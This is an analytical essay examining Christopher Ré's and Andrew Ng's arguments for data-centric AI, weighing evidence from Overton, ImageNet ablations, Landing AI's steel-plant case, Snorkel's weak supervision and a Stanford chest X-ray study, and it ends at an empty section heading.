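# Christopher Ré's public advocacy of data-centric AI

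## Ré's argument that training data matters more than models

Christopher Ré is a professor of computer science at Stanford University, where he leads the research group Hazy Research. From about 2016 he argued, in talks and later in blog posts, that machine-learning models were becoming commodities that anyone could obtain ready-made, and that training data would determine which AI systems succeed or fail. People now call this position data-centric AI, which means improving an AI system mainly by systematic work on its data, with little or no change to the model. Model-centric AI, the older approach, means taking the data as given and changing the model or its training algorithm.

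Ré's Stanford University biography lists best-paper awards in database theory (2012), database systems (2014) and machine learning (2016). He also holds a MacArthur Fellowship and has co-founded four companies. *Chris Re*, a profile by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, names them as SambaNova, Snorkel, Lattice (part of Apple since 2017) and Inductiv (part of Apple since 2020). Snorkel AI gives him a commercial interest in the argument. It began by selling software for labelling data, and Deutscher (2026), in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*, reports that its revenue is running at $375 million a year.

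Suppose a shop wants a program that picks out the complaints among its customers' messages. Someone marks each of 10,000 old messages "complaint" or "not a complaint". The marked messages are the training data, and each mark is a label. The model is a mathematical function that takes in a message and outputs a guess. Training gradually changes the function's many adjustable values so that its guesses match the labels as often as possible. The architecture is the design of the function, which for a neural network includes its kinds of layers and how they connect.

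Suppose the program misses sarcastic complaints, such as "Wonderful, a third week without my parcel". A model-centric engineer would try another architecture, while a data-centric engineer would read the messages and might find that the labellers had marked most of the sarcastic ones "not a complaint". In that case, a better architecture would only reproduce the labelling mistake more accurately.

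### The argument, step by step

Ré set out his argument in *The Road to Software 2.0 or Data-Centric AI*, a jokey and admittedly biased retrospective that Hazy Research published on 20 June 2021. The Stanford AI Lab's blog published a more serious version. "Software 2.0" is AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's term for software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following code written by a programmer. Ré was already using the term in 2019, when he gave a keynote called *Software 2.0 and Snorkel* at an O'Reilly conference in New York. The term "data-centric AI" came later, and Andrew Ng adopted it for his own campaign in 2021.

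In 2016 and 2017, a new model seemed to come out every week. Ré's argument starts from his group's forecast that some large, well-funded laboratory would keep refining these models until anyone could use them, and that the weights (the values adjusted during training) would then be put online. By 2021 this had largely happened, and anyone could download and run models from sites such as Hugging Face.

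Researchers usually download a finished dataset, and Ré points out that "data" literally means "that which is given". Engineers building a product are given no such dataset. They have to collect, merge, clean and label their training data, a long process that the post compares to wading through a sewer. Ré's group saw that this process could be engineered and began writing programs that produce training data, an approach they called data programming. According to O'Reilly's *The road to Software 2.0*, Ré said at one of the publisher's conferences that automation had advanced considerably in data collection and model generation, but that labelling and cleaning remained hard to automate.

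Ré's June post barely addresses why data would not become a commodity as models have. He argued in a September 2021 talk, summarised in Snorkel AI's *Snorkel’s Journey to Data-Centric AI, with Chris Ré* (2021), that training data encodes one organisation's particular problem and so is of little use to anyone else. The shop's complaints, for example, would not help a hospital. His argument depends on this claim, because without it data would offer no more advantage than models do, but the claim has not held up perfectly. In 2025, as Deutscher reports, Snorkel AI stopped selling software for making training data and began selling finished datasets. These are hardly commodities, since tens of thousands of human experts write the tasks in them. Still, if finished datasets sell this well, at least some valuable training data must be less tied to its owner's problem than Ré supposed.

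The post then describes how Ré and colleagues at Apple noticed teams writing model after model when they should have been trying to understand their problem and how the data expressed it. He called this "new-model-itis" and attributed it to writing models being fun ("dessert", he calls it) and a way to avoid the mess of the real problem. An attendee's notes on the September talk, *What I Learned From The Future of Data-Centric AI 2021*, date the observation to 2017, the year Apple bought Lattice. The evidence is anecdotal, and Ré doesn't give the number of teams or hours lost. Snorkel AI's summary adds that teams that audited their data built better applications, but it neither names the teams nor measures the difference.

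Ré concludes that effort should move from models to data. I think the difference between "commodity" and "unimportant" matters here. A model may account for most of a system's accuracy and still give its owner no edge, because every competitor has downloaded the same one. So the commodity argument, if it holds, can help a team with a product decide where to spend its next month. It isn't a ranking of the causes of progress in AI, although slogans like "AI is driven by data—not code" suggest that it is. Ré was more careful elsewhere. According to the summary of his September talk, data against models "isn't a binary question", and the same month he and Simran Arora published a post titled "What Data-Centric AI is Not".

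### The Stanford seminar and Apple's Overton

Five months before the post, on 27 January 2021, Ré gave a seminar at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The abstract in Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Chris Re* (2021) adapts the phrase about software eating the world to "machine learning is eating software". It lists the resulting problems, including how to learn from weak supervision (labels from cheap, imperfect sources instead of careful hand labelling) and how to monitor such systems over the years. According to Gotopia's *Software 2.0 and AI as an Engineering Discipline*, Ré told the audience that models "have become a commodity" and that people in machine learning would do better to work where even the most powerful models still fall short, such as on subtle interactions and ambiguous terms.

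Much of that work lies in the "tail", the inputs that are each rare but together numerous. A model can do badly on the tail while its average score looks fine, because each rare case barely moves the average. One of the systems in the abstract, Bootleg, works out which person or thing a name refers to. Hazy Research had introduced it two months earlier in a post titled "Chasing the Tail".

Gotopia also asked Danny Lange, a senior vice president at the games-software company Unity, about Ré's view. Lange called Ré "a bit ahead of the curve" and said that building a strong model is not that simple and that details still matter with complex models. This is a fair objection where no ready-made model fits the task, as was the case for many tasks in 2021. It is a weaker objection to Ré's forecast, and Lange added that Unity was itself working on a service to provide computer-vision models to more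 kinds of users.

Ré's main exhibit was Overton, a system that Apple had been using in its products for over a year when Ré, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Overton*, described it. Their running example is the question "how tall is the president of the united states?" To answer it, a system must find the names in the question, match them to database entries, recognise that the user wants a height, and settle on the right person, whom the question never names. An engineer gives Overton two files:

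- The schema lists the kinds of input and the tasks. It specifies no architecture and no layer sizes.
- The data file holds the examples, along with their labels and the source of each label.

The sources may contradict one another, so Overton estimates how accurate each one is and computes the probability that each training example has the correct label. It then generates the code for a neural network and trains the network, taking those probabilities into account. Engineers then improve the product by correcting or adding labels, often for a "slice", a subset they have tagged because it matters to them, such as questions about nutrition. In the seminar, Ré said of this set-up, "There's no mention of a model, there's no mention of parameters".

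Overton, rather than the engineers, chooses the model. It runs a coarse search over architectures, deciding for instance between two standard kinds of network, and gives the network a little extra capacity for each slice. This extra capacity produced the most striking gain in the paper. One product improved by more than 50 points of F1 (a score out of 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms) on a slice of rare, complex ambiguities, "using the same training data". An engineer had to study the data to know which slice to tag, but the gain came from a change to the model.

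Ré and colleagues report 40%, 65%, 72% and 82% fewer errors across four products than the systems Overton replaced, or between 1.7 and 5.6 times fewer. The abstract gives a narrower range, 1.7 to 2.9. Apple was reporting on its own product, gave only relative figures and disguised some of the tasks, so no outsider can repeat the measurement. I think the paper is good evidence that a large company could run products for a year without its engineers writing model code, and that quality did not suffer. It is much weaker evidence about what reduced the errors. Overton replaced a mixture of neural networks and hand-written rules with one network that learns all the tasks together, and the labels changed too, so we can't tell from the error figures how much of the improvement came from better data.

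A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing Ré's claim. Increasing the training set from about 30,000 examples to a million raised quality by more than 12% on two tasks and by 5% on a third. Adding BERT, then a leading pretrained language model, almost always changed quality by less than 2%, though it did help on one task when training data was scarce. On these three tasks, more data, most of it weakly labelled, therefore improved quality more than a better model did, but it took 32 times as much data. BERT also dates from 2018, so the experiment did not test the large models that came later.

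### Ten points against a few tenths

Outsiders can roughly check one claim in the June post. Ré writes that most progress on benchmarks after 2017 came from how people feed data to machines. This was worth ten points of accuracy "in round numbers", while better models were "squeaking out a few tenths". The Hazy Research version credits the ten points to data augmentation, which means making extra training examples by altering existing ones, such as by cropping or rotating images. The Stanford AI Lab version credits them to augmentation, weak supervision and similar techniques. The Hazy Research version also shows a chart from Papers with Code, a site that collected benchmark results, but neither version names the benchmark.

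The best available comparison is on ImageNet, a standard test of classifying photographs. Three months before Ré's post, *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) took a well-known 2015 architecture and added newer techniques one at a time. The last column below groups the steps by what each one changes.

| Step, in the order added | Accuracy (%) | Change | What it alters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
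| Original ResNet-200 | 79.0 | | |
| Smoother learning-rate schedule | 79.3 | +0.3 | Training algorithm |
| Longer training | 78.8 | −0.5 | Training algorithm |
| Averaging the weights over time | 79.1 | +0.3 | Training algorithm |
| Label smoothing (less absolute labels) | 80.4 | +1.3 | Labels, by a fixed rule |
| Skipping layers at random | 80.6 | +0.2 | Training algorithm |
| RandAugment (random image changes) | 81.0 | +0.4 | Training images |
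| Dropout (switching off units at random) | 80.7 | −0.3 | Training algorithm |
| Weaker penalty on large weights | 82.2 | +1.5 | Training algorithm |
| Squeeze-and-Excitation | 82.9 | +0.7 | Architecture |
| ResNet-D | 83.4 | +0.5 | Architecture |

Training methods added 3.2 points and architecture changes added 1.2, so Ré was right that new architectures deserve less credit than they tend to get. But most of the training methods are not data techniques. Only RandAugment changes the images, and it added 0.4 points. Even if label smoothing is counted as a data technique, which is generous because it corrects no labels and adds no information, data techniques added 1.7 of the 4.4 points. The rest came from changing the architecture or the training algorithm, which are both model-centric.

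These numbers depend on the order of the steps, because the techniques interact. Longer training, for example, only helps once other methods prevent overfitting, and a different order might have attributed more of the improvement to RandAugment. In a separate test by Bello and colleagues, RandAugment and label smoothing together raised the same network from 82.5% to 85.2%. That 2.7-point gain is larger than the gain from the two architecture changes, but well short of ten points. The study also somewhat favours Ré's argument, because the researchers deliberately made only minor architectural changes.

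Ré's figure looks more plausible if "data" includes additional training images. Bello and colleagues list ImageNet records of 88.4% to 90.2%, all of which used extra images. They also trained a mid-sized network of their own on 130 million additional images labeled by another model. It reached 86.2%, compared with 84.4% for a much deeper network trained without the extra images. The gap between the original 79.0% and the 90.2% record is about the size Ré had in mind. However, several of the record-holders also used new architectures or much larger images, so not all of the gap can be attributed to data.

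Progress in augmentation had also slowed. A researcher in Ré's group reports, in an overview of augmentation on the Stanford AI Lab blog, that the group's new method beat RandAugment by 0.59 and 1.24 points on two smaller image benchmarks. Bello and colleagues add that augmentation helps most on small datasets, and that many of the training methods they studied are not used when a model trains on hundreds of millions of images. Overall, the ImageNet evidence supports Ré's doubts about new architectures, but not a ratio of ten points to a few tenths.

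### The group's collection on GitHub

Both versions of the post end by inviting readers to use and add to a planned collection of work on data, which was scattered across many research papers. Ré's group planned to gather pointers to this work on GitHub, a site where people share and jointly edit code and documents, so that newcomers could learn the field and experienced researchers could send in additions. The Stanford AI Lab version also announced a workshop, which took place that December. According to Stanford HAI's *Data-Centric AI* (2022), the workshop's organisers had recently released DCBench, a set of puzzles that score people on tasks such as cleaning a dataset on a budget or finding the groups of examples on which a trained model fails.

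The group also asked for case studies from anyone working on real applications "that have benefited from a data-centric viewpoint". This is a sensible way to collect teaching material, but it leaves an obvious gap in the evidence, because teams that cleaned their data and saw no benefit had no reason to respond.

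## Andrew Ng's campaign and the objections to the framing

Andrew Ng founded the Google Brain research lab, and hundreds of thousands of people have taken his machine-learning course. On 24 March 2021 he gave a talk urging AI developers to become data-centric, and he summarised it the same day in a letter, *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*. He wrote that an AI system is code plus data, and that researchers had spent decades improving the code while holding the data fixed. Ng wanted teams, especially those with fewer than 10,000 examples, to try holding the code fixed and improving the data. Fortune (2022) reported that by June 2022 he was telling businesses this shift was as important as the earlier one to deep learning.

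Ng cares most about consistent labels. Two people transcribing the same recording might write "um, yes please" and "um … yes please". Both are acceptable, but the model is trained on two different labels for the same sound.

Ng (2021), in *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng*, supports this with a result from learning theory. Suppose a factory inspects pills for scratches. If every scratch longer than 2.5 mm counts as a defect, a model can learn the labelling rule exactly, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. If the labellers contradict one another, no rule fits all the labels, and the gap between the model's error and that of the best possible model shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. Both rates are worst-case guarantees. Under them, halving the error takes twice as many examples in the first case, and halving the gap takes four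 times as many in the second. This is why Ng thinks 50 clean images can be enough for some factory problems.

Ng (2022) turned the idea into a routine, set out as five tips in *Tips for using a data-centric AI approach*. A team trains a model and finds the kind of example on which it does worst, such as scratches. Two people then label the same images of scratches. Where they disagree, the team picks a rule and adds it to the labelling instructions, with pictures of borderline cases. The team also throws out bad images, such as blurred ones, and collects more where it has too few. Then it retrains the model and starts again. Ng says the tips fit images, audio and text better than spreadsheets. He also says the model is increasingly a solved problem for small datasets, but less so for really massive ones.

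### The steel plant

Ng's main example is a steel plant that wanted software to spot 39 types of defect in steel sheets with 90% accuracy. Its existing system was 76% accurate. Several teams spent months trying other architectures and settings without improving on that. An engineer from Landing AI, the company Ng founded and runs, then worked on the data and passed 90% in about two weeks. 1Cademy's *Comparison of Improvements to Code and to Data* (2021) reports gains of 0% from work on the model and 16.9% from work on the data. If these are percentage points, accuracy rose to about 93%, which is also the figure in Landing AI's own account, *LandingLens Deep-Learning Software Cracks Complex Steel Inspection Code* (2021).

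Ng illustrates what went wrong with one defect, specks of lubricant on the steel. Two labellers drew boxes around the specks in different styles, and the earlier teams never noticed. This defect can't account for much of the gain, because only about 30 of the roughly 10,000 images showed it. If every image counts equally and the test images have a similar mix, getting all 30 right adds 0.3 points. Even if every type of defect counts equally, one type out of 39 is worth at most 2.6 points. Most of the 16.9 points almost certainly came from a broader clean-up. Landing AI describes one in which temporary workers labelled images using an illustrated "Defect Book" and the plant's experts checked their work.

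The comparison is also less clean than it sounds, because the team built a new model and spent some of its time, though "less than 10%", on model iterations. A bigger worry is that the engineers may also have corrected the labels on the test images. That would raise the score even with an unchanged model, because some of its earlier "errors" would have been the labellers' inconsistencies. Neither Ng nor Landing AI says whether this happened, but it's a realistic possibility, since even the test sets of standard benchmarks such as ImageNet contain many wrong labels.

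The steel plant example shows that a team can spend months on a model while a serious problem remains in its data, but one example chosen by a vendor doesn't show how often this happens. Ng mentions a similar result with solar panels but gives no figures. A fair test would cover many projects, give both approaches the same budget and starting point, and score them on labels that neither side had worked on.

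### Ng, Ré and the name

Many people credit Ng with the term "data-centric AI". PyData London's *Models schm-odels* (2022), the abstract of a talk by winners of a competition that Ng's companies ran, says he coined it. Ré remembers it differently. In his June 2021 post for Hazy Research, he writes that "professionals" started using the term after "the octopus", Snorkel's mascot, got venture funding. He writes that Ng then found it "a not-totally-embarrassing name", and thanks him for giving a great talk. The Stanford AI Lab version of the post says only that "others" came up with the term.

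Ng says the term "didn't exist on the internet in its present form" before his March talk, and that he was happy to see Snorkel AI, "led by a friend", put it on its homepage afterwards. Both accounts can be roughly right if people around Snorkel used the term first and Ng made it famous. Neither man claims to have invented it. Ré's argument is older than the term, though Ng says his own teams had also been working on the idea for a few years.

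Ng and Ré soon spoke at the same events. Bagul's *Recap* (2021) lists both as speakers at The Future of Data-Centric AI, an online event that Snorkel AI held in September 2021. On 14 December Ng opened a workshop on data-centric AI at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The programme lists an afternoon keynote titled "Alex Ratner and Chris Re - The Future of Data Centric AI" (Ratner is another co-founder of Snorkel AI). Ng's write-up, *The NeurIPS Data-Centric AI Workshop Was Amazing!* (2021), reports 100 papers and eight invited speakers, and mentions Ratner's talk but not Ré.

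Their programmes overlap, but Ng offers a procedure that a factory engineer could start using right away, while Ré wants a science. In Hazy Research's *What Data-Centric AI is Not*, from September 2021, Ré and Simran Arora write that the central challenge is to develop "the theory, algorithms, and norms" for managing an AI system's data, and that the field is more than "a collection of ad hoc tricks". They expect theory to come more easily for data than for models, because statisticians have studied data distributions for decades and nobody has comparable tools for neural networks. Ng also complains that people mistake data-centric AI for a mere mindset, but the research he wants is mostly about better tools.

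The difference is clearest when labellers disagree. Ng wants the team to find the disagreement and rewrite the instructions until it goes away, and he explicitly doesn't want a majority vote. Ré's group accepts the contradictions and, as in Overton, estimates how far to trust each source. Ng's method takes little effort and is probably better for 50 images, but nobody can talk through every disagreement in a dataset of ten million. Ng says that datasets of that size need more automation.

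### An old idea and a false choice

In their abstract, the competition winners ask of data-centric AI, "isn't this what we have always done?" Ré and Arora largely say yes. In the September post for Hazy Research, they trace training on lower-quality labels back to at least the 1990s, and data augmentation arguably to Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks in the 1950s. But they argue that old techniques can matter more when circumstances change, as happened with deep learning, which wasn't new in 2014 either. Models now work well out of the box, so more of the remaining difficulty lies in what they fail to learn automatically. Companies also keep AI systems running for years and have to maintain them.

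That is a good answer to "why now?", but it makes data-centric AI a change of emphasis rather than a discovery. Ng has a related problem because he likes the old joke that 80% of machine learning is cleaning data. If that's true, practitioners were already spending most of their time on data, as he wants them to. His point has to be that they did this work haphazardly and got little credit for it, which is plausible.

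A second complaint is that nobody has to choose between improving data and improving models. *Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the two approaches complementary, and *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*, from an MIT course on the subject, says that one should do both. The course recommends training a baseline model, using it to find faults in the data, fixing them, and only then trying other models. Improving the data this way therefore depends on having a decent model.

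Ré and Arora agree here as well. "It's not 'either-or'", they write, and they ask for fewer "artificial hot takes". This is somewhat inconsistent for a group whose slogans had put data above code. The most charitable reading is that the slogans were meant to provoke, and the Stanford AI Lab version of the June post does call the original idea "intentionally provocative". But the softer position leaves little to dispute. The September post says that data can "sometimes" have more impact than changes to the architecture, which hardly anyone would deny. Its only substantial claim is that improving quality by inventing a new model is now harder than improving it by working on the data. That could be false, and the post gives no figures for it.

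The strict version, with the model held fixed, is still in use. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026), a paper on software that reads documents, defines data-centric AI this way and says that work on vision-language models and on fine-tuning large language models has validated the approach. Holding the model fixed is a sensible way to measure what better data adds, but it can't show that improving the data was the better use of effort, because it doesn't measure what the same effort would have achieved on the model.

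### Code in production

Polyzotis and Zaharia's paper at the NeurIPS workshop, *What can Data-Centric AI Learn from Data and ML Engineering?* (2021), draws on their experience of building platforms that serve thousands of applications. They report that in many teams, the experimenters hand the production engineers the training code rather than the dataset or the finished model. Because the data keeps changing, the engineers run that code on current data to produce a model, much as a programmer compiles a program. When a hospital buys new scanners, for instance, last month's model no longer fits the images.

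Polyzotis and Zaharia are friendly to data-centric AI, and the code they mean isn't a cleverer architecture. But they think researchers focus too much on building one excellent dataset once. This criticism applies more to Ng's method than to Ré's. If the data changes every day, people can't meet daily to discuss borderline scratches, but a team can rerun programs that produce labels. The paper singles out such programs as well suited to changes in the task. Some teams, such as those building autocomplete for private messages, aren't allowed to look at their data at all. Ng says that the work continues after deployment, but his method still relies on someone looking at the examples.

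*What's the next frontier for Data-centric AI?* (2025) makes a version of the same criticism. It describes current methods as improving a fixed dataset, and proposes AI agents that identify missing data and collect it. This description is slightly unfair to Ng, whose routine in 2021 included collecting more examples of whatever the model got wrong. But an engineer decided what to collect. Handing that decision to an agent would be a real change, and it would also blur the line between improving the data and improving the system.

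### Maxims that fail

Another paper at the workshop, *On Data-centric Myths* (Marcu and Prügel-Bennett, 2021), found counter-examples to two intuitions from the theoretical literature. One is that data should have as few dimensions (roughly, separate measurements per example) as possible. The other is that altering training data, known as augmentation, should preserve the data's distribution, meaning how often different kinds of example occur and what they look like. *FMix* (2020) had already noted that all but the simplest augmentations distort the distribution, and that one called MixUp works well even though its images look quite unlike real ones.

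Neither intuition is among Ng's tips, so the paper doesn't refute his advice. A counter-example also shows only that a rule has exceptions. The paper is more of a problem for Ré's bet that decades of statistics give data-centric theory a head start. If natural ideas about distributions mislead people as soon as they train a neural network, some of that statistical knowledge may not carry over. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett conclude that the field needs a theory that takes more account of data, which Ré also wants.

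Ng's tips have exceptions. At the Snorkel AI event, someone asked how a model would learn to handle blurred images if the team had thrown them all away. Ng replied that it was a judgement call, and that a team could drop three odd images out of 50 but should perhaps keep them if the real system will receive many like them. His advice that almost any labelling standard is better than none also needs care. If a factory sets its limit for scratches at 2.5 mm but customers reject pills with 2 mm scratches, the labels will be consistent but the model will learn the wrong rule. And when people disagree about whether a comment is toxic, they may hold different views, so forcing them to agree discards information.

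### Advocates who sell data tools

Almost everyone promoting data-centric AI in 2021 had a commercial interest in it. Ré's company, Snorkel AI, ended its summary of his September talk by describing its own approach. Ng runs Landing AI, and the steel case study is a sales brochure with the sales team's email address on every page. He gave his October talk at an event run by Scale AI, which sells labelled data. As evidence that the movement was growing, he cited companies, including Scale and Snorkel, that had put the phrase on their homepages. Even Polyzotis and Zaharia worked at Databricks, which sells data platforms.

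None of this makes the argument wrong. Ré was calling models commodities before Snorkel had venture funding, and people often start companies because they already believe something. Commercial interest has more effect on which examples get published. A company has good reason to publish the project that went from 76% to 93%, and little reason to publish one where two weeks of relabelling achieved nothing. The number of success stories is therefore weak evidence, and a comparison that someone without a stake can repeat is much stronger. Outsiders can't repeat the steel plant comparison because they don't have its images or labels.

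## Snorkel and chest X-rays as evidence

Snorkel is a fairer test of Ré's argument than the steel plant, because his group released the code and outsiders have run their own comparisons. It also applies the argument quite literally, since the user leaves the model alone and writes programs that label the training data. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, describe three steps:

1. Experts write labelling functions, which are short programs that each label some examples and abstain on the rest.
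2. A statistical model, the label model, estimates how reliable each function is and combines the votes into a probability for each example.
3. An ordinary model, such as a neural network, trains on those probabilities.

In an example from Snorkel AI's summary of Ré's September 2021 talk, a program has to decide which names in a document belong to people and which to hospitals. "Saint Francis" is a hospital here, but an off-the-shelf classifier labels it a person, with or without some extra rules. A lookup in a database of hospital names labels it correctly.

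Ré gave no accuracies, so suppose the database is right 90% of the time and the other two functions 60% each, that they make mistakes independently, and that people and hospitals are equally common. The odds of being right are then 9 to 1 for the database and 1.5 to 1 for each of the others. The two votes for "person" together count for 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the odds are 9 to 2.25 in favour of "hospital", a probability of 0.8, although the majority voted for "person". During training, the final model's penalty on this example is 80% of its penalty if the label were "hospital" plus 20% of its penalty if the label were "person".

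The final model is useful because the functions often abstain. In one test by Ratner and colleagues, none of 33 functions voted on a sentence linking magnesium to the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. A network trained on the other examples still recognised the link.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

In practice nobody knows the 90% in advance. The label model has to infer it from how often the functions agree.

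A vote for "hospital" counts as +1 and a vote for "person" as −1, and the true answer is coded the same way. A vote multiplied by the truth is therefore +1 when the vote is right and −1 when it is wrong. If a function is right with probability p, this product averages a = 2p − 1, which is 0.8 for the database and 0.2 for each of the others. When two independent functions' votes are multiplied together, the truth cancels out because its square is always 1, so the product averages a₁a₂. Measuring this average requires no true labels.

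Let the database be function 1. The three averages are then:

- a₁a₂ = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- a₁a₃ = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- a₂a₃ = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

The product of the two averages that involve the database, divided by the one that doesn't, is a₁². So a₁ = √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8, and p₁ = 0.9. The negative root, −0.8, fits the votes equally well, so the method also has to assume that the functions are mostly better than guessing.

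The formula is sensitive to sampling error when the labeling functions are weak. An average of 0.04 means that the two weaker functions agree 52% of the time. If they agreed 51% of the time in a small sample, the formula would give a₁ = 1.13, which is impossible because a₁ cannot exceed 1.

Copied functions are a more serious problem. If function 3 repeats function 2, they always agree, so a₂a₃ appears to be 1. The formula then gives a₂ = √(0.16 × 1 / 0.16) = 1, a perfect score for a function that is right 60% of the time. This error cuts the database's accuracy to 58%. Ratner and colleagues give an even worse case, in which five identical functions that are no better than a coin toss appear perfect and five excellent ones appear useless. Ré's example comes close to copying, because both votes for "person" come from the same classifier.

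Snorkel looks for pairs of labelling functions that agree unusually often and models their correlation. When Ratner and colleagues pooled 125 overlapping functions written by different people, modelling the correlations brought the label model to 56.6 F1, compared with 50.0 for the best individual's set.

### Results at Stanford and Google

The 125 functions came from a user study. Ratner and colleagues invited 15 researchers, all of whom could program, to a workshop to write functions that find married couples in news articles. The workshop lasted seven hours, including two and a half hours for writing functions. One person wrote none. The other 14 participants' models averaged 30.4 F1, while models trained on seven hours' worth of labels from paid online workers (about 2,500 labels at ten seconds each) averaged 20.9.

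The comparison counts teaching time against Snorkel, though a practised user wouldn't need to be taught again. But it also treats an hour of a researcher's time as equal to an hour of an online worker's, which costs much less. The comparison is most relevant to fields such as medicine, where an expert has to do the labelling anyway.

Models trained on Snorkel's labels scored close to models trained on large hand-labelled sets when Ratner and colleagues and their collaborators wrote the labelling functions. The table shows the final model's score with three kinds of training label. The X-ray scores are AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one, so guessing would score 50%.

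| Task | Measure | Equal-weight votes | Label model | Hand labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | F1 | 42.0 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples in the news | F1 | 52.8 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Abnormal chest X-rays | AUC (%) | 67.0 | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Sentiment of tweets about weather | Accuracy (%) | 62.5 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Weighting the votes added between 1.4 and 5.0 points. According to Ratner and colleagues, weighting helps most when each example gets a moderate number of votes. With very few votes, the labeling functions rarely conflict, and with a great many, the majority is nearly always right.

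Google's version handled much larger datasets. In *Snorkel DryBell*, Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) used it to train simple classifiers for two content tasks. To detect a particular topic, one developer wrote ten functions and ran them on 684,000 unlabelled examples. The resulting classifier matched one trained on 80,000 hand labels. To detect a category of products, they used eight functions and 6.5 million examples, and the classifier matched one trained on 12,000 hand labels. Classifiers trained on 175,000 hand labels for the topic and 50,000 for the products scored about five F1 points higher.

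These savings look smaller once all the hand labels are counted. The developers used 11,000 hand-labelled examples for the topic task and 14,000 for the product task to write the functions and tune the classifiers. On the product task, that is more than the 12,000 labels the functions supposedly replaced. The saving on the topic task is much more convincing.

Much of the knowledge in the functions also came from Google's existing models, such as its topic models and name recognisers, and from its database of facts. Adding the resources that were too slow, costly or private to use in the live product improved F1 by 52% on average. This is a clever way to reuse what a company already has, but it is hard to credit the improvement to data rather than models.

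The product task does show one way programs can beat hand labels. Google had decided to add accessories and parts to the category, which meant relabelling or discarding every example previously marked "not in the category". With labelling functions, a developer can edit the rules and run them again.

A third deployment, on real-time events, combined 140 sources and found 58% more events of interest than a crude rule that flagged an event if any source did. Google kept the details of its quality measure private.

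### How many clean labels would do instead?

According to Snorkel AI's summary, "at no point in this flow do we require any hand-labeling", but the experiments did use some labelled data. Ratner and colleagues assumed a small labelled set for development, and Google's labelled sets were larger.

In *Weaker Than You Think* (2023), Zhu, Shen and colleagues tested five methods of training on weak labels, using eight English-language datasets. Such methods normally rely on some clean (carefully checked) labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Without clean labels, none of the methods did noticeably better than the weak labels they had trained on. Once there were more than about ten clean labels per class, training directly on them beat the weakly supervised methods on most datasets.

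A team can also train on the weak labels first and then on the clean ones. Zhu and colleagues found that this helps when clean labels are very scarce. With 50 clean labels per class, it improved on training with clean labels alone by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

None of the five methods is Snorkel's label model, so the study doesn't show that Snorkel weighs votes badly. But it casts doubt on whether weak labels are worth collecting when someone could label a few hundred examples in an afternoon. One likely reason for the change since 2017 is that Zhu and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a huge amount of text, which needs far fewer examples than the networks Ratner and colleagues used. If so, Ré was right that good models would become free to download, and their availability made his own group's method less necessary. The result also fits Ng's advice to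 collect a few dozen consistent labels better than it fits Ré's programme of managing millions of noisy ones.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the old datasets were too easy. On four of six older datasets, weak labels stopped helping before a model had 200 clean labels, which confirms Zhu and colleagues' finding. On two harder tasks, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types and Amazon reviews into 31 product categories, weak labels kept helping until the model had over 1,000 clean labels.

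Part of this disagreement comes from counting labels in total rather than per class. For the bank questions, 1,000 labels is only 13 per type, not far from Zhu and colleagues' ten. At ten seconds each, 1,000 labels would take less than three hours, and writing the 209 functions for that task probably took longer. The count also leaves out the labelled examples that the researchers consulted while writing functions, such as the 250 for the Amazon task.

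Weak supervision does better on specialised work. For one task, a law graduate student wrote functions to find unfair clauses in websites' terms of service. With 200 clean labels alone, the model scored 35 F1. Adding the weak labels from these functions raised the score to 58. Few companies can get thousands of labels from lawyers, so this is close to the situation Snorkel was meant for. Improving the functions also helps. On a chemistry task, revising them with advice from a doctoral student doubled the number of clean labels needed to match weak supervision, from 800 to about 1,600.

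The label model did less well in the same study. A simple majority vote and a method from 1979 did best, slightly ahead of Snorkel's label model. FlyingSquid, a later label model from Ré's group that uses three-way comparisons like the formula above, did worst. On two of the three tasks reported in detail, it was no better than leaving out the weak labels. The label model's gains at Google were also modest, improving F1 over equal weights by 7.7% on one content task and only 1.9% on the other. Most of Snorkel's value seems to come from getting experts to write down what they know, and much less from the mathematics that combines their votes.

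Zhang and colleagues are not entirely independent. Snorkel AI lists the last author, Frederic Sala, as its chief scientist, and he was previously a postdoc associated with Ré's group. The paper gives only his university affiliation. Still, the code is public, and the finding about label models is hardly favorable to the company.

### The chest X-ray study

In the September talk, Ré also described a year-long project with Stanford's medical school on classifying chest X-rays. He said switching between ready-made models changed accuracy by only two or three points and the quality and quantity of the labels mattered much more.

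The published study that fits this description is *Assessment of Convolutional Neural Networks for Automated Classification of Chest Radiographs* (2018), by Dunnmon, Yi and colleagues, including Ré. They trained networks to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, using up to 200,000 images with labels from the radiologists' original reports, and tested the networks on 1,000 images that experts had carefully relabelled.

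Ré's claim about models holds up. Three standard networks, published between 2012 and 2017, performed almost equally well, and the best had an AUC of 96%. Even an older method without a neural network reached 93%. But three points matter more near the top of the scale, where going from 93% to 96% removes over 40% of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

His claim about labels is only partly right. Networks trained on 2,000 images did much worse than those trained on 20,000, so the quantity of labels mattered up to that point, but going from 20,000 to 200,000 made no significant difference. Health Imaging's trade report was headlined *Stanford researchers find more data isn’t better when training AI to classify*, which is almost the opposite of Ré's summary.

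The study gives Ré little support on label quality. Dunnmon and colleagues concluded that carefully checked labels are necessary for testing a model, but ordinary labels from a single radiologist are good enough for training it. All the training labels came from the original reports, so the experiment couldn't measure the benefit of cleaner ones. Ré may have had unpublished comparisons in mind. The published results suggest that beyond 20,000 images, neither more labels nor a different modern network would have made much difference.

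### Collapsed lungs and hidden subclasses

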